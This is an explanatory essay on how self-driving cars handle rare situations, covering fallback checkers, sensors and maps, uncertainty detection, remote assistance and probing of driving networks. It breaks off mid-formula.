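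Simple checks can still prevent many crashes. *SafetyNet* (2021) tested a learned planner in simulation with and without a rule-based fallback layer. The layer reduced collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, but increased overly passive driving by 29.5%. It stepped in mainly for errors of geometry, when a planned path left the drivable surface, came too close to other road users, hit something or steered too abruptly. The experiment is strong evidence that rules can catch a planner's bad paths when the system has represented the scene correctly, but it provides little evidence about scenes the system has misunderstood.

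A checker can have its own perception system, but this helps only if the two systems make different mistakes. *The Safety Shell* (2023), which compares several designs, identifies this as a basic limit, along with false alarms that switch the car to its fallback. BMW's Level 3 system, Personal Pilot L3, uses a form of voting, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). It calculates safety limits separately from each sensor and switches to a fallback path if the car breaks the limits from at least two sensors. This prevents a single faulty sensor from triggering the fallback, but it also means the system won't switch for a hazard that only one sensor detects.

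Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) proposed two separate driving systems. One would use only cameras and the other only lidar and radar, as Business Insider reported. If each missed a hazard once in about 30,000 hours, and their misses were independent, both would fail together about once in a billion hours. Engineers could test each system on a manageable amount of data. But the misses will not be independent if heavy rain affects all the sensors, or if neither system has a category for what is in the road. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) suggests a backup perception path without AI. That should avoid errors from training, although a simpler system will recognise less.

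Waymo's validation layer could do better on floodwater than a simple rule because it is a learned model, which can recognise things nobody wrote a rule for. But it could also miss them for the same reasons as the network it checks. A simple rule is easier to prove correct but covers fewer situations.

Mobileye assigns safety to a fast, reflexive system and reasoning about the whole scene to a slower one. It says the slower system's decisions do not affect safety. This division works for choosing a lane, but not for a flooded road or a burning vehicle, where the car has to understand the scene to detect the danger.

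### The dispute over sensors and maps

Waymo and Tesla also disagree about what information the software should receive. Waymo uses lidar for the shape of the scene, cameras for signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar for speed and for measuring through heavy rain, fog or dust. Thirumalai told Axios that visibility was far better in training when all three worked together, but he gave no figures. He argues that AI cannot make sense of something the sensors failed to detect.

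Elon Musk has called lidar a crutch. According to TecnoAndroid, Elluswamy says that supposed experts have always insisted on lidar, radar and detailed maps, and that Tesla is proving them wrong with cameras alone, at lower cost. Cost matters, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned in 2017 that expensive designs would never reach millions of cars. But cost has no bearing on what a camera can detect in fog. Tesla would need to show that its cars either drive safely in such conditions or reliably stop.

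Musk considers high-definition maps a mistake because roadworks and detours keep changing the road. Waymo treats its map as a "prior", an expectation about the road that the car combines with its sensor readings. When visibility is poor, the map supplies information about lanes that the cameras may miss. It also leaves the onboard computer more capacity for whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign. Musk's objection would be decisive if the car followed its map blindly, but a car that uses the map as a prior can cope with changes to the road if it notices when the map is wrong.

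A company's choice of sensors does not determine how it builds its software. Mobileye describes Waymo's approach as centred on lidar, Tesla's as camera-only and its own as centred on cameras. It says its own system, like Waymo's, combines several specialised AI systems. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) also describes a map made from crowdsourced data, which is one way to keep the structure while reducing the cost.

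### Are the designs converging?

Understanding AI argues that Waymo and its rivals are more alike than either side admits. Waymo has replaced many hand-built modules with a few large ones and trains them end to end. Without the sensor fusion encoder, its network would look much like Tesla's or Wayve's. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo said in 2025 that there was no consensus yet on whether a single component would be better.

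Tesla and Wayve have also moved towards explicit components. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz think that Tesla bought 2,000 lidars to help train its network's explicit outputs. The lidars could supply accurate distances for training, even though the cars Tesla sells have none. Wayve's published diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", although Understanding AI could find no details of how it works. Both companies have a reason to play down such components, because they have presented themselves to investors as a break with older methods.

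Waymo and Tesla have converged in how they train their networks, but much less in how their cars operate on the road. Waymo's cars use lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras and rejects such maps. Tesla's engineers can remove the explicit outputs after training, whereas Waymo keeps its own running so that the validation layer can use them. If both networks recognised the woman beside the van but planned a path too close to her, Waymo's separate check should reject the path. A Tesla running without the explicit outputs would depend on the network that made the mistake to correct it.

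## The case that rare situations demand human-like reasoning

A rule-based checker and a network trained only on driving can both fail when they encounter floodwater. But a person who has never seen a flooded underpass can work out that deep water stops engines and hides the road surface. Some researchers and companies conclude that automated cars need this kind of general knowledge.

Proponents of human-like reasoning argue that rare situations are too numerous and varied for engineers to train a car on each one. People handle situations they have never met by applying what they know about objects, causes and other people's intentions. Proponents conclude that a system without that knowledge will fail in situations its training data don't cover, and that adding data only postpones the failure.

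Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, compares collecting rare cases to a game of Pokémon. He told Tech Brew in February 2026 that this works badly because there are so many rare situations that a car keeps encountering new ones. Olson says a 16-year-old fresh from driving lessons has seen very little but can reason through what she hasn't seen. He also distinguishes strange objects from strange behaviour. General-purpose vision software handles someone carrying a disco ball down the street fairly well. Situations that depend on what people are doing and why, such as the road worker holding a stop sign, are harder.

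### What Marcus and Cummings think is missing

In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus traces the problem to how machine learning works. A system trained on one set of data does well on another if the two are similar, but a car on the road may meet situations unlike those in its training data. In 2016 Marcus first gave the example of a parade. A person with little experience of parades sees a crowd and decides to stop and wait, whereas a car may not recognise the crowd because it doesn't match the individual pedestrians in its training data. By 2023 he accepted that rain and snow had become less of a problem, but a driverless car in San Francisco had just got stuck in concrete, and he argued that safety still depended "too much on the vagaries of data, and not enough on reasoning".

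The parade is not his best example, since a car could stop for any crowd without knowing what a parade is. But it would need to know more to decide whether to wait five minutes or turn round.

In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), Mary Cummings, who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics center, borrows a distinction from cognitive science. Bottom-up reasoning builds a picture of the world from sensor readings, and top-down reasoning uses expectations to fill in what the sensors miss. When snow covers part of a lane line, a driver sees the visible pieces and infers where the rest runs. Cummings argues that machine learning reasons only from the bottom up, detecting patterns without the sense of causality that a driver needs in a new situation.

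Cummings ranks driving tasks by how much uncertainty they involve, extending a scheme that Jens Rasmussen published in 1983. *Skill* covers automatic actions, such as staying in a lane. *Rules* cover set procedures, such as stopping at a stop sign. *Knowledge* lets a driver infer which procedure applies when branches hide part of the sign. *Expertise* is the judgment a driver needs when several signs contradict each other. Cummings accepts that learned systems can perform well at the skill level, which may include most driving, if their sensors are reliable. She thinks they cannot handle the upper levels.

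One of Cummings's examples is a collision in Las Vegas in November 2017. A truck driver backed slowly towards a driverless shuttle and expected it to back up too, as a human driver would have done. The shuttle did not, and the two collided. But she also mentions that the shuttle could not drive in reverse. Even if it had understood the truck driver's intentions perfectly, it could not have backed away, though it might have stopped farther from the truck.

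Engineers can also supply some expectations directly, as Waymo does with its map of the lanes. A map cannot show what a truck driver plans to do, so Cummings's argument is much stronger for human behaviour than for lane lines.

Cummings expects that combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, a popular remedy for these weaknesses, will also fail because neither can handle high uncertainty. She thinks the field needs a new kind of computation based on context and cause. Until that exists, she would not let AI run safety-critical systems without significant human oversight.

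In September 2026 she put more weight on unpredictability, telling Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that neural networks are "nondeterministic by design", so a language model gives different answers to the same question. She said people in transport underestimate how much this raises the chance of a wrong answer. This objection to driving networks is weaker than it sounds. A chatbot's answers vary because its software chooses words partly at random, and engineers can switch that off. But even a network that always responds the same way to the same image may respond differently to two images that look alike to a person, which is closer to the brittleness she described in 2021.

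### The argument from cognitive science

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Brenden Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) made a broader version of the claim, about machine intelligence in general. They reviewed research on human learning and argued that, to match it, machines need to build causal models that explain the world as well as recognising patterns in it. In their view, machines should also start with intuitive theories of physics and psychology, a basic grasp of how objects move and what people want and believe. They also need compositionality, the ability to combine familiar parts into new ideas.

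Koopman's encounter with the dog on its hind legs illustrates all three. He may never have seen a dog standing like that in the middle of a road, but he knew that dogs pull on leashes, that a body leaning at an odd angle needs something to hold it up, and that a person standing nearby might be the owner. He could combine these facts to guess that there was a cable across the road. A system that had learned only how drivers respond to dogs would have no basis for inferring one.

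This is a good account of why people need so few examples, but it doesn't prove that a network can't acquire the same knowledge from a very large number of them. Lake and colleagues also wrote before the arrival of the large language models that driving companies now use.

### Companies that accept the premise

Several companies agree that a car must reason about unfamiliar situations, and think they can build one that does. Olson says that a system based on memorisation needs hundreds of millions of miles of data, while one that models how people behave needs far less. PlusAI (2025), a self-driving software company, admits that no model can anticipate everything. The company uses a fast end-to-end model called Reflex for everyday driving, alongside a second model called Reasoning. The second model checks for anything unfamiliar or ambiguous and suggests a response, such as slowing down or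 changing lanes.

In January 2026, NVIDIA announced Alpamayo, a set of AI models, simulation tools and driving data. Some of the models write out reasons for their driving. An article from the University of Leicester presents Alpamayo as an answer to situations that "demand judgement rather than rote response", such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van.

Language models offer one answer to Marcus's complaint about scarce data. A car's recordings may contain no parades, but the internet text and images used to train a language model include thousands of descriptions of them. Marcus thinks language models have the same weakness as driving networks, because both depend more on their data than on reasoning. Even if he is wrong, a design like PlusAI's has to detect that a situation is unusual before the slower model can help. The road worker's stop sign looks ordinary, so the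 fast model might drive past it without signalling any uncertainty.

### How people anticipate hazards

The argument also relies on a claim about people, and psychologists have tested parts of it. In hazard-anticipation experiments, people watch or drive through scenes in which a danger develops, and researchers record whether and how soon they respond. *Hazard Perception, Presence, and Simulation Sickness* describes one such set-up, with six simulated routes of about three minutes each. Drivers could anticipate each hazard from about 50 metres away, and researchers counted early braking or lifting off the accelerator as anticipation.

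Experienced drivers are generally better than novices at responding to hazards. In the video test in *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, they responded to more hazards, responded faster and rated the hazards as riskier. Earlier research cited in *Hazard Perception, Presence, and Simulation Sickness* found that their advantage grew when a hazard was hidden but predictable. Eye-tracking suggests one reason. According to the review *Self-explaining roads*, all drivers look at things that stand out, but only experienced drivers look at inconspicuous things that are crucial for driving. Children do worse than adults, and *Game-based situation awareness training for child and adult cyclists* reports that they find it especially hard to notice hazards such as a vehicle hidden behind parked cars.

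These findings don't fit well with Olson's example of the teenager. A 16-year-old already knows a lot about objects and intentions, yet she is worse at anticipating danger than someone who has driven for years. *Self-explaining roads* attributes the difference to statistical regularities that drivers learn from the road, such as where hazards tend to appear. *Exploring hazard anticipation and stress while driving* cites a similar explanation, that experienced drivers recognise cues from situations they remember. Tesla and Wayve expect their networks to learn similar things. *A Link Between Attentional Function, Effective Eye Movements, and Driving Ability* supports another possibility, that controlling the car takes up so much of a novice's attention that little remains for watching the road. If so, novices may already have the right knowledge but lack the attention to use it.

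Olson could reply that people learn all this from very little driving. Someone who drives an hour a day accumulates about 1,800 hours in five years, a tiny fraction of what Tesla's fleet can produce in a day. General knowledge plausibly explains why people need so much less. The experiments also use hazards that a driver could predict, so they are weak evidence of how people handle something entirely new.

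### How people miss what is in front of them

People can also fail to notice a hazard in plain view. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment in which Pammer and colleagues showed people images of roads, taken from inside a vehicle, for 1.5 seconds each and asked them to judge whether each scene was safe to drive in. When an unexpected person appeared, 10% of participants failed to report a child running towards the road, and more than half missed an adult or child standing close to it.

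Crash researchers use the term "looked but failed to see" when a driver pulls out in front of a vehicle they should have seen. The simulator studies in *The 'Saw but Forgot' error* suggest that some of these drivers did see the vehicle but then forgot it. Drivers pulling out at junctions failed to report an approaching motorcycle on 13% to 18% of occasions. Their eye movements were much the same whether they reported it or not. When they failed to report it, they had made more head movements and waited longer after first looking at it, which gave them more time to forget.

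Attention also fades on long drives. In four hours of simulated driving, Cummings's team found that people's brain activity dropped, on average, after about 20 minutes.

A driver who understands motorcycles can still hit one if she forgets it is coming. A car that watches in every direction and never gets tired could therefore be safer overall than a person while understanding much less. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026). Domonoske (2026), in *Are robotaxis finally here?*, points out that the comparison includes people who were driving very badly, and that robotaxis can make "weirder mistakes" than people do. The crash figure is also an average over mostly ordinary driving,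 so we can't tell from it how the cars perform in rare situations.

### Reaching the same behaviour by another route

Even if people handle rare situations by reasoning, a machine may not have to. Training on rare cases can work if what a network learns from one case helps it with the next. A network trained on examples of pedestrians, cyclists and dogs emerging from behind vans, hedges and skips may learn to slow down whenever something blocks its view. It would then also slow down beside a parade float, even if its training included no floats and it had no concept of a parade.

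This works as long as similar visible cues have the same underlying cause. It fails when similar scenes require different actions, as with the person leaning on a fixed stop sign and the worker holding a loose one. The argument for reasoning is strongest in these cases, but nobody knows what share of rare situations they make up.

### Predictions that failed, and the critics' replies

Critics have sometimes been too confident about what learned systems could not do. In 2021 Cummings told Molly Wood, in *Self-driving cars might never be able to drive themselves*, that a network trained on a million images of stop signs would fail to recognise one with a strand of kudzu, a climbing plant, across its top 20%, because that exact image was not in its training data. EV Obsession, an openly pro-Tesla blog, published a rebuttal from a pseudonymous Twitter user, who said that networks learn to detect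 the red octagon and white letters and to ignore minor obstructions. The rebuttal is right in principle, because a network that recognised only exact matches would fail on almost every new photograph, but neither side reported a test.

*Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes how a team led by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, found that its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, had trouble with stop signs behind foliage. The boxes it drew around them flickered. The team trained a model to find such signs and sent it to customers' cars, which returned tens of thousands of new examples. Training on these improved the system's accuracy. Cummings was right that leaves caused trouble, but wrong to suggest that the approach could not deal with them. She could fairly reply that a person doesn't need tens of thousands of examples to recognise a stop sign behind a branch. She had already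 called this kind of repair "finger-in-the-dyke engineering" and asked how much of it was practical.

The evidence on altered signs is similarly mixed. Cummings cited a 2017 experiment in which four black and white stickers made a vision system read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, reported that signs from that line of research did not fool two standard detectors. However, researchers at UC Irvine (2025) showed that multicoloured stickers could make the sign recognition in consumer vehicles miss real signs or detect ones that weren't there. The weakness has persisted through several generations of software, although a deliberate attack is a harsher test than an ordinary obstruction such as an overgrown hedge.

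Cummings's commercial predictions have done worse. She told Wood that she did not expect self-driving cars to become commercially viable for anyone until the field changed its approach, and that Tesla would never have a robotaxi programme. Waymo and Tesla both run driverless taxis now, which is far more than her argument led her to expect, though it doesn't prove that either business is viable.

Cummings replies that these cars do not really drive themselves, because remote operators are "babysitting them", a point Marcus also made in 2023. She cites a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic while they waited to hear from their operators. This is good evidence that the cars still depend on people in some unusual conditions, but weaker evidence that they cannot reason, since a car may ask for confirmation because its designers chose to be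 cautious.

Roadworks may provide a better test. In an opinion piece, *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, the climate campaigner Hatlestad (2026) writes that Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways in May 2026 after they repeatedly drove into closed construction zones. She adds that three of them later entered another closure and that California banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November. If her account is accurate, Waymo's cars were still failing, after hundreds of millions of miles, in a situation most human drivers handle routinely. But closed lanes are common enough to train on, so the cause could be poor perception or an outdated map rather than a lack of reasoning.

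## The case for designing around failure: limits, safe stops and remote help

A safety engineer would ask what led Waymo's cars into closed construction zones, and also why nothing stopped them. Safety engineers assume that every part of a system will sometimes fail, and they judge a design largely by what happens when one does. Koopman applies this thinking to automated cars. He argues that they will always meet situations they misunderstand, so safety depends on restricting where they drive, detecting when they can't handle a situation, stopping them safely and calling a person. On this view, a car may understand much less than a human driver and still be acceptable, as long as the whole system, including the people who support it, keeps the risk low enough.

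### What counts as an edge case

Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing or under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. Heavy parkas, for example, are an edge case for a model trained only in summer. Defenders of robotaxis often use the term for a situation too rare to matter much, usually after a car has done something embarrassing. Koopman concludes that any mistake a car makes, unless its equipment is faulty, is by definition an edge case. That goes too far, because a network can also fail in a familiar situation if its training rewarded the wrong thing, such as progress over caution. But his definition is useful because it directs attention to what the developers trained for rather than how strange a scene looks to onlookers.

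Developers usually respond to an edge case by collecting more data. Koopman thinks they can never cover every rare situation this way, partly because the world keeps changing. Many of these situations are also local. His examples are chairs that residents put out to reserve parking spaces, the chaos outside schools on the first day of term, and students who run across a busy road because their class starts in a few minutes.

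Retraining may also fail to fix a known problem. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that unwanted behavior is harder to remove from end-to-end models, but he calls this speculation.

He doesn't expect developers to catch every edge case. They need to catch enough of them that people will accept the remaining risk, and he thinks this is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

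### Two standards for systems that will fail

Two safety standards put this approach into practice. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken. A camera may work exactly as designed and still provide too little information in low sun. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous, as in these examples:

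| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A pedestrian waiting at the kerb in daylight | Deep water, once engineers know that the car cannot judge its depth |
| **Unknown** | A strange vehicle that nobody anticipated but the car avoids anyway | People in yellow clothing, before Koopman's team found that its system had trouble detecting them |

Engineers try to shrink both hazardous groups. They look for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and road tests. Once they know about a hazard, they can improve the software or stop the car from driving in conditions where the hazard arises. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors closed in 2024, restricted its cars in this way in its early days in San Francisco. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a frequent passenger, recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that Cruise suspended its service whenever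 there was a hint of fog, which was annoying because San Francisco is often foggy. Such limits make a car safer without improving its understanding of the road, but they also make it less useful.

The unknown hazards are the difficult group because engineers can't count them directly and can only estimate how many remain from how often testing still reveals new ones.

UL 4600, a 2020 standard that Koopman helped to write, covers the argument that the whole system is safe enough. Developers make this argument in a *safety case*, a set of claims with the reasoning and evidence for each. To support a claim that its taxis will not drive into deep water, a company might argue that the cars detect standing water and stop, and that a remote assistant then sends them another way. The evidence would have to include tests of the detector and the brakes, and records of how quickly and accurately the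 assistants respond.

UL 4600 lists topics that the safety case must address. It also calls for an independent assessment and for the company to keep checking its claims after the cars are on the road. It does not set a pass mark or prescribe a technology. If the safety case assumes that assistants answer within 30 seconds and they start taking five minutes, the company has to treat this as a safety problem even if nobody has been hurt. A safety case can still be persuasive but wrong, particularly if the company overlooked a hazard.

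### How a car might detect that it is out of its depth

A car cannot stop or call for help at the right moment unless it detects that something is wrong. The network's own confidence, the obvious signal, can be very misleading.

Consider Koopman's imaginary model that has trained only on dry days and wet days. Suppose it classifies the road by computing a score for "dry" and a score for "wet", then converts them into probabilities with the formula

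p(wet) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_wet − s_dry))

On a damp road the scores may be almost equal, so the model gives each answer a probability of about 50%, which is a helpful warning. But a flooded road may have the features of a wet road, such as shine and reflections, more strongly than any training image. If the scores differ by 10, the model gives "wet" a probability of 99.995%. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, so the model cannot output "neither". The car may then drive into the flood at a speed suitable for a wet road.

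In 2019 Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that, for a common type of neural network, confidence in its predictions approaches 100% as inputs move further from the training data in almost any direction.

One remedy is to *calibrate* the network, so that it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern networks were often overconfident, and that engineers could largely correct this by dividing all the scores by a single number, chosen using data held back from training. But a number that works for familiar kinds of data may not work for unusual ones. If the number is 2, the model's confidence that the flooded road is merely wet falls only to 99.3%.

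Engineers can also train an *ensemble* of several networks, each from a different random starting point, and measure how much their outputs differ. On an ordinary wet road, five networks might all output speeds between 38 and 41 km/h. Their training data doesn't determine the right speed in a flood, so their outputs there might range from 5 to 40 km/h, and engineers could program the car to stop when the spread is this wide. When Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods in 2019, ensembles performed best on unfamiliar data, though they too became less reliable as the data became more unfamiliar. Running five networks also takes more computing power, and networks trained on the same data may all make the same mistake.

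A *density score* measures how far an input lies from the training data. A simple version records the average and normal variation of the network's internal numbers during training, then flags any scene whose numbers fall far outside that range. It can flag the flood even if the network classifies the road as merely wet with high confidence. More elaborate versions have failed in surprising ways. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles and found that the models assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the training photographs.

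All of these methods detect strange inputs better than they detect combinations of ordinary inputs that change what the car should do. They could easily miss the road worker's stop sign, because its meaning depends on the relation between the hand and the pole. Designing for failure therefore reduces how much a car needs to understand, but the car must still understand enough to recognise when it needs help.

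Engineers could make the detector more sensitive, but then it would raise more false alarms. Suppose it checks the scene once a second and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks. Each car would average 3.6 false alarms an hour, and a fleet of 1,000 cars would average one every second.

### Four conditions for remote help

When a driverless car asks for help, a remote assistant looks at images from the car and answers a question or suggests a path. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use these assistants. Koopman sets four conditions for remote assistance to be safe, and the replies to Markey help show how well the companies meet them.

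**The car has to detect when it needs remote help.** Koopman calls this a huge technical challenge because of overconfidence. Brooks describes a possible failure outside his house in San Francisco in November 2025. A delivery driver was unloading a pallet that stuck out past the side of a truck, and an empty Waymo tried to squeeze through the gap. Brooks walked towards the car until it backed up, but it tried twice more before turning round. He infers that it eventually called for help and that someone redirected it, which would mean it called too late.

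Koopman (2026) says in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* that a car should reduce the risk as soon as it detects something unusual, without waiting for a remote assistant to answer. Motional, a robotaxi developer, told Senator Markey that its cars make a safe manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop, when they ask for help. Waymo said its cars sometimes ask for more context even when they could confidently proceed.

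A remote assistant has to understand the scene, which may require information that a live camera view doesn't show. Koopman asks how an assistant would know whether a pedestrian on the ground had tripped or been struck, or whether the car had passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the replies, focuses on transmission delays. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. A car at 40 km/h travels less than three metres in 250 milliseconds. That delay would matter a great deal if the assistant were steering, but much less if the car has stopped and requested help. A bigger concern is the time an assistant needs to understand a complex scene, which Koopman estimates may be tens of seconds.

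**A remote assistant needs enough time and authority to act.** Companies differ sharply on how much control they give their assistants. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gives them none. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but said it had never used the tool outside training. Tesla lets its assistants drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. More control makes it easier to rescue a stranded car, but transmission delays and security flaws can then do more harm.

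If no help comes, the car has to handle the problem on its own. Aurora says its trucks would then make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Engineers call the resulting state a *minimal risk condition*. It may still be dangerous, because it is only the safest option available. For example, a car that detects a flood only after driving into it can stop immediately, but it will be standing in water.

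**Self-driving cars need safeguards that limit the harm when a remote assistant is wrong.** On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin approached a stopped school bus with its red lights and stop signs on. According to Koopman's account of the federal investigation, the car sent a query to an assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car illegally passed the bus, as three human drivers had done before it.

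All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice. In his report, Markey says the school bus case casts doubt on this, and asks whether the assistant lacked an American driving licence or received outdated images because of a slow connection. Waymo's foreign-licensed assistants work abroad, so an assistant in Michigan probably had an American licence.

A self-driving car can reject a path suggested by a remote assistant if its sensors detect something in the way. Waymo has published a video in which one of its cars waits for a cyclist to pass before following a suggestion. But when a car requests help determining whether a school bus's signals are active, it does so because its software is uncertain, so it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. Koopman makes the same point about a car that requests help determining whether a traffic light is red.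 He recommends training, qualifying and monitoring assistants to keep such errors rare. A company could also require two assistants to agree before a car passes a school bus, though it would need more staff.

### The San Francisco power cut

The power cut that Cummings cited began on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire left about 130,000 homes and businesses without electricity. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymos stopped at intersections with hazard lights flashing, while others stopped in the middle and forced drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it a day later, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

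Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that this is right. The company reported that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some of the delayed cars added to the congestion. Waymo said it had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new.

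On this account, the cars recognised an unusual situation and asked for help. There is no sign that the assistants misread the scene or gave bad advice. The system failed because there were too few assistants to answer in time and a car waiting for an answer could block an intersection.

A small team can normally serve a large fleet because cars need help at different times. If each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of asking for help in any given minute, and the requests are independent, about ten will ask in a typical minute, and more than 20 will ask less than 0.2% of the time. A power cut can make many cars ask at once. Waymo has not said how many assistants were working that day, but it had about 70 on duty at any time two months later. If 70 people each took 30 seconds per request, they could answer 140 a minute. Brooks guesses that perhaps 1,000 Waymos were on the road. If they had all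 asked at once, the last would have waited about seven minutes, and many would soon have reached another dark traffic signal.

Koopman wants companies to plan for such surges, including those that hurricanes and earthquakes would cause. More staff might not be enough, because an earthquake could also disrupt the mobile network that support workers rely on, as Brooks points out. Motional and Nuro, another developer, say their cars stop safely if they lose their connection. This is sensible for one car, but a whole fleet stopping at once could block the streets that ambulances need.

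Waymo's main technical remedy was to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". Brooks sees this as removing a safety feature that Waymo should have made unnecessary before it expanded. He may be right, but Waymo's account leaves out how often an assistant's answer changed what a car was going to do, which would settle the matter. If the assistants almost always confirmed the car's plan, the checks added delay but very little safety.

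The remedy also shows why understanding still matters to this approach. A person who passes three dark signals and a row of dark shops concludes that the power is out and doesn't need to ask about the fourth signal. Waymo's update gives its cars that information from an outside source. A car that can work out the common cause of several problems makes fewer requests, which leaves the assistants free to help cars that need them.

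### Do cars with remote staff drive themselves?

Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, argues that Waymo has not delivered what the industry promised. When he made his predictions in 2018, "self-driving car" meant a car with no driver on board and no remote driver giving it instructions. He lists three groups of people who support Waymo's cars: customer agents who take reports from passengers, assistants who tell the cars what to do, and gig workers who do jobs such as shutting doors that passengers leave open. He says these cars look like Level 4 from the outside but fall somewhat short of it.

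Waymo replies that its remote assistants advise the cars but do not drive them. They don't monitor the cars, and they respond only when a car sends a request. The car keeps driving while it waits, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant answers.

Waymo has the better argument about the term "Level 4", because SAE's definition allows remote assistance. But Brooks also objects on economic grounds. Removing the driver was meant to save money, and every remote worker reduces that saving. He expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether robotaxis are profitable.

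In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman agrees that nobody is steering robotaxis from overseas, but says that a remote assistant who decides whether a light is red is doing part of the driving. He regards a robotaxi service as a hybrid of computer and human drivers, and in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025) he expects it to remain one throughout this decade and probably the next. He does not object to this if the combination is safe.

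Koopman does object when companies deny that assistants have a safety role. A person who phones a friend for advice remains responsible for what they do with it, but a machine cannot be held accountable. If a company says that the assistant only advised and the car made the decision, there may be nobody to blame for a crash. He would hold assistants and their employers accountable for any harm they could have avoided.

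All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars ask for help, so it is still unclear how much these services depend on people. Waymo said the raw number was not material to judging its system's performance, and that requests per mile had fallen. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and only about 6% now. That suggests its cars handle such obstacles better, but it doesn't show whether they ask for help less often overall.

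Brooks writes that cars are believed to need help every few miles, but he gives no source. Waymo's staffing figures allow a rough check. Its cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 miles an hour, so 70 assistants working at once would have about ten seconds for each mile. If each request took 30 seconds, they could handle one every three miles only by working without a pause. Brooks's figure is therefore near the most the assistants could handle, unless most requests take very little time.

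Even an exact rate would be hard to interpret, because a cautious car may request help more often than a reckless one. Markey also asked what proportion of requests led a person to change the car's plan, which would show more clearly how much the cars rely on human judgment. Waymo, Aurora and May Mobility gave no figure for that either.

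## What driving networks represent internally

Researchers can estimate what a car fails to understand from how often it asks for help, and they can also examine the network itself. Tesla and Wayve expect training to produce an internal quantity for anything that affects driving, such as which way the woman beside the van is facing. In 2026, several teams looked for such quantities.

Finding such a quantity doesn't show that the network uses it. A researcher can *decode* information from a network if it can be worked out from the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a scene. The network uses that information only if changing it changes the car's path. For example, a researcher could probably decode the van's colour from many driving networks, but the colour should make no difference to the driving. It is dangerous if a network's activations contain the woman's exact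 position but the path it plans doesn't depend on that position.

### Braking because the brake light is on

A network can also use the wrong information, like the one in Elluswamy's example that brakes because tree branches are shaking. In 2019 Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described a form of this shortcut learning in imitation learning and called it causal confusion. In their example, braking turns on a dashboard light that is visible to the camera, and a network trained on the recordings can learn to brake because the light is on.

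Such a network can score very well on recorded driving. Suppose the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds, the camera records ten images a second, and the light changes one image after the pedal does. A network that copies the light is wrong in only two of every 600 images, once when the driver starts to brake and once when she stops. It is right 99.7% of the time without recognising pedestrians. But once it controls the car, nothing turns the light on, so the car never brakes.

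De Haan and his colleagues found that in simple simulated control tasks and Atari games, networks that also received the expert's previous action could perform worse than networks that didn't. A real car's recent speed poses the same problem, because a car that is slowing down usually continues to slow down. More recordings of the same kind don't help, because the dashboard brake light comes on with the braking in all of them. To address this, the researchers trained a network that could work with any subset of the possible cues, then found the right subset by letting the network act or by asking an expert.

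### Decoding with linear probes

A linear probe is a deliberately simple test of what a researcher can decode. To test whether a network represents the direction in which pedestrians are facing, we would run it on thousands of images of pedestrians without changing the network, and save its activations. People would label each pedestrian as facing the road or facing away. We would then choose a weight for each activation so that the sum

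s = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ + b

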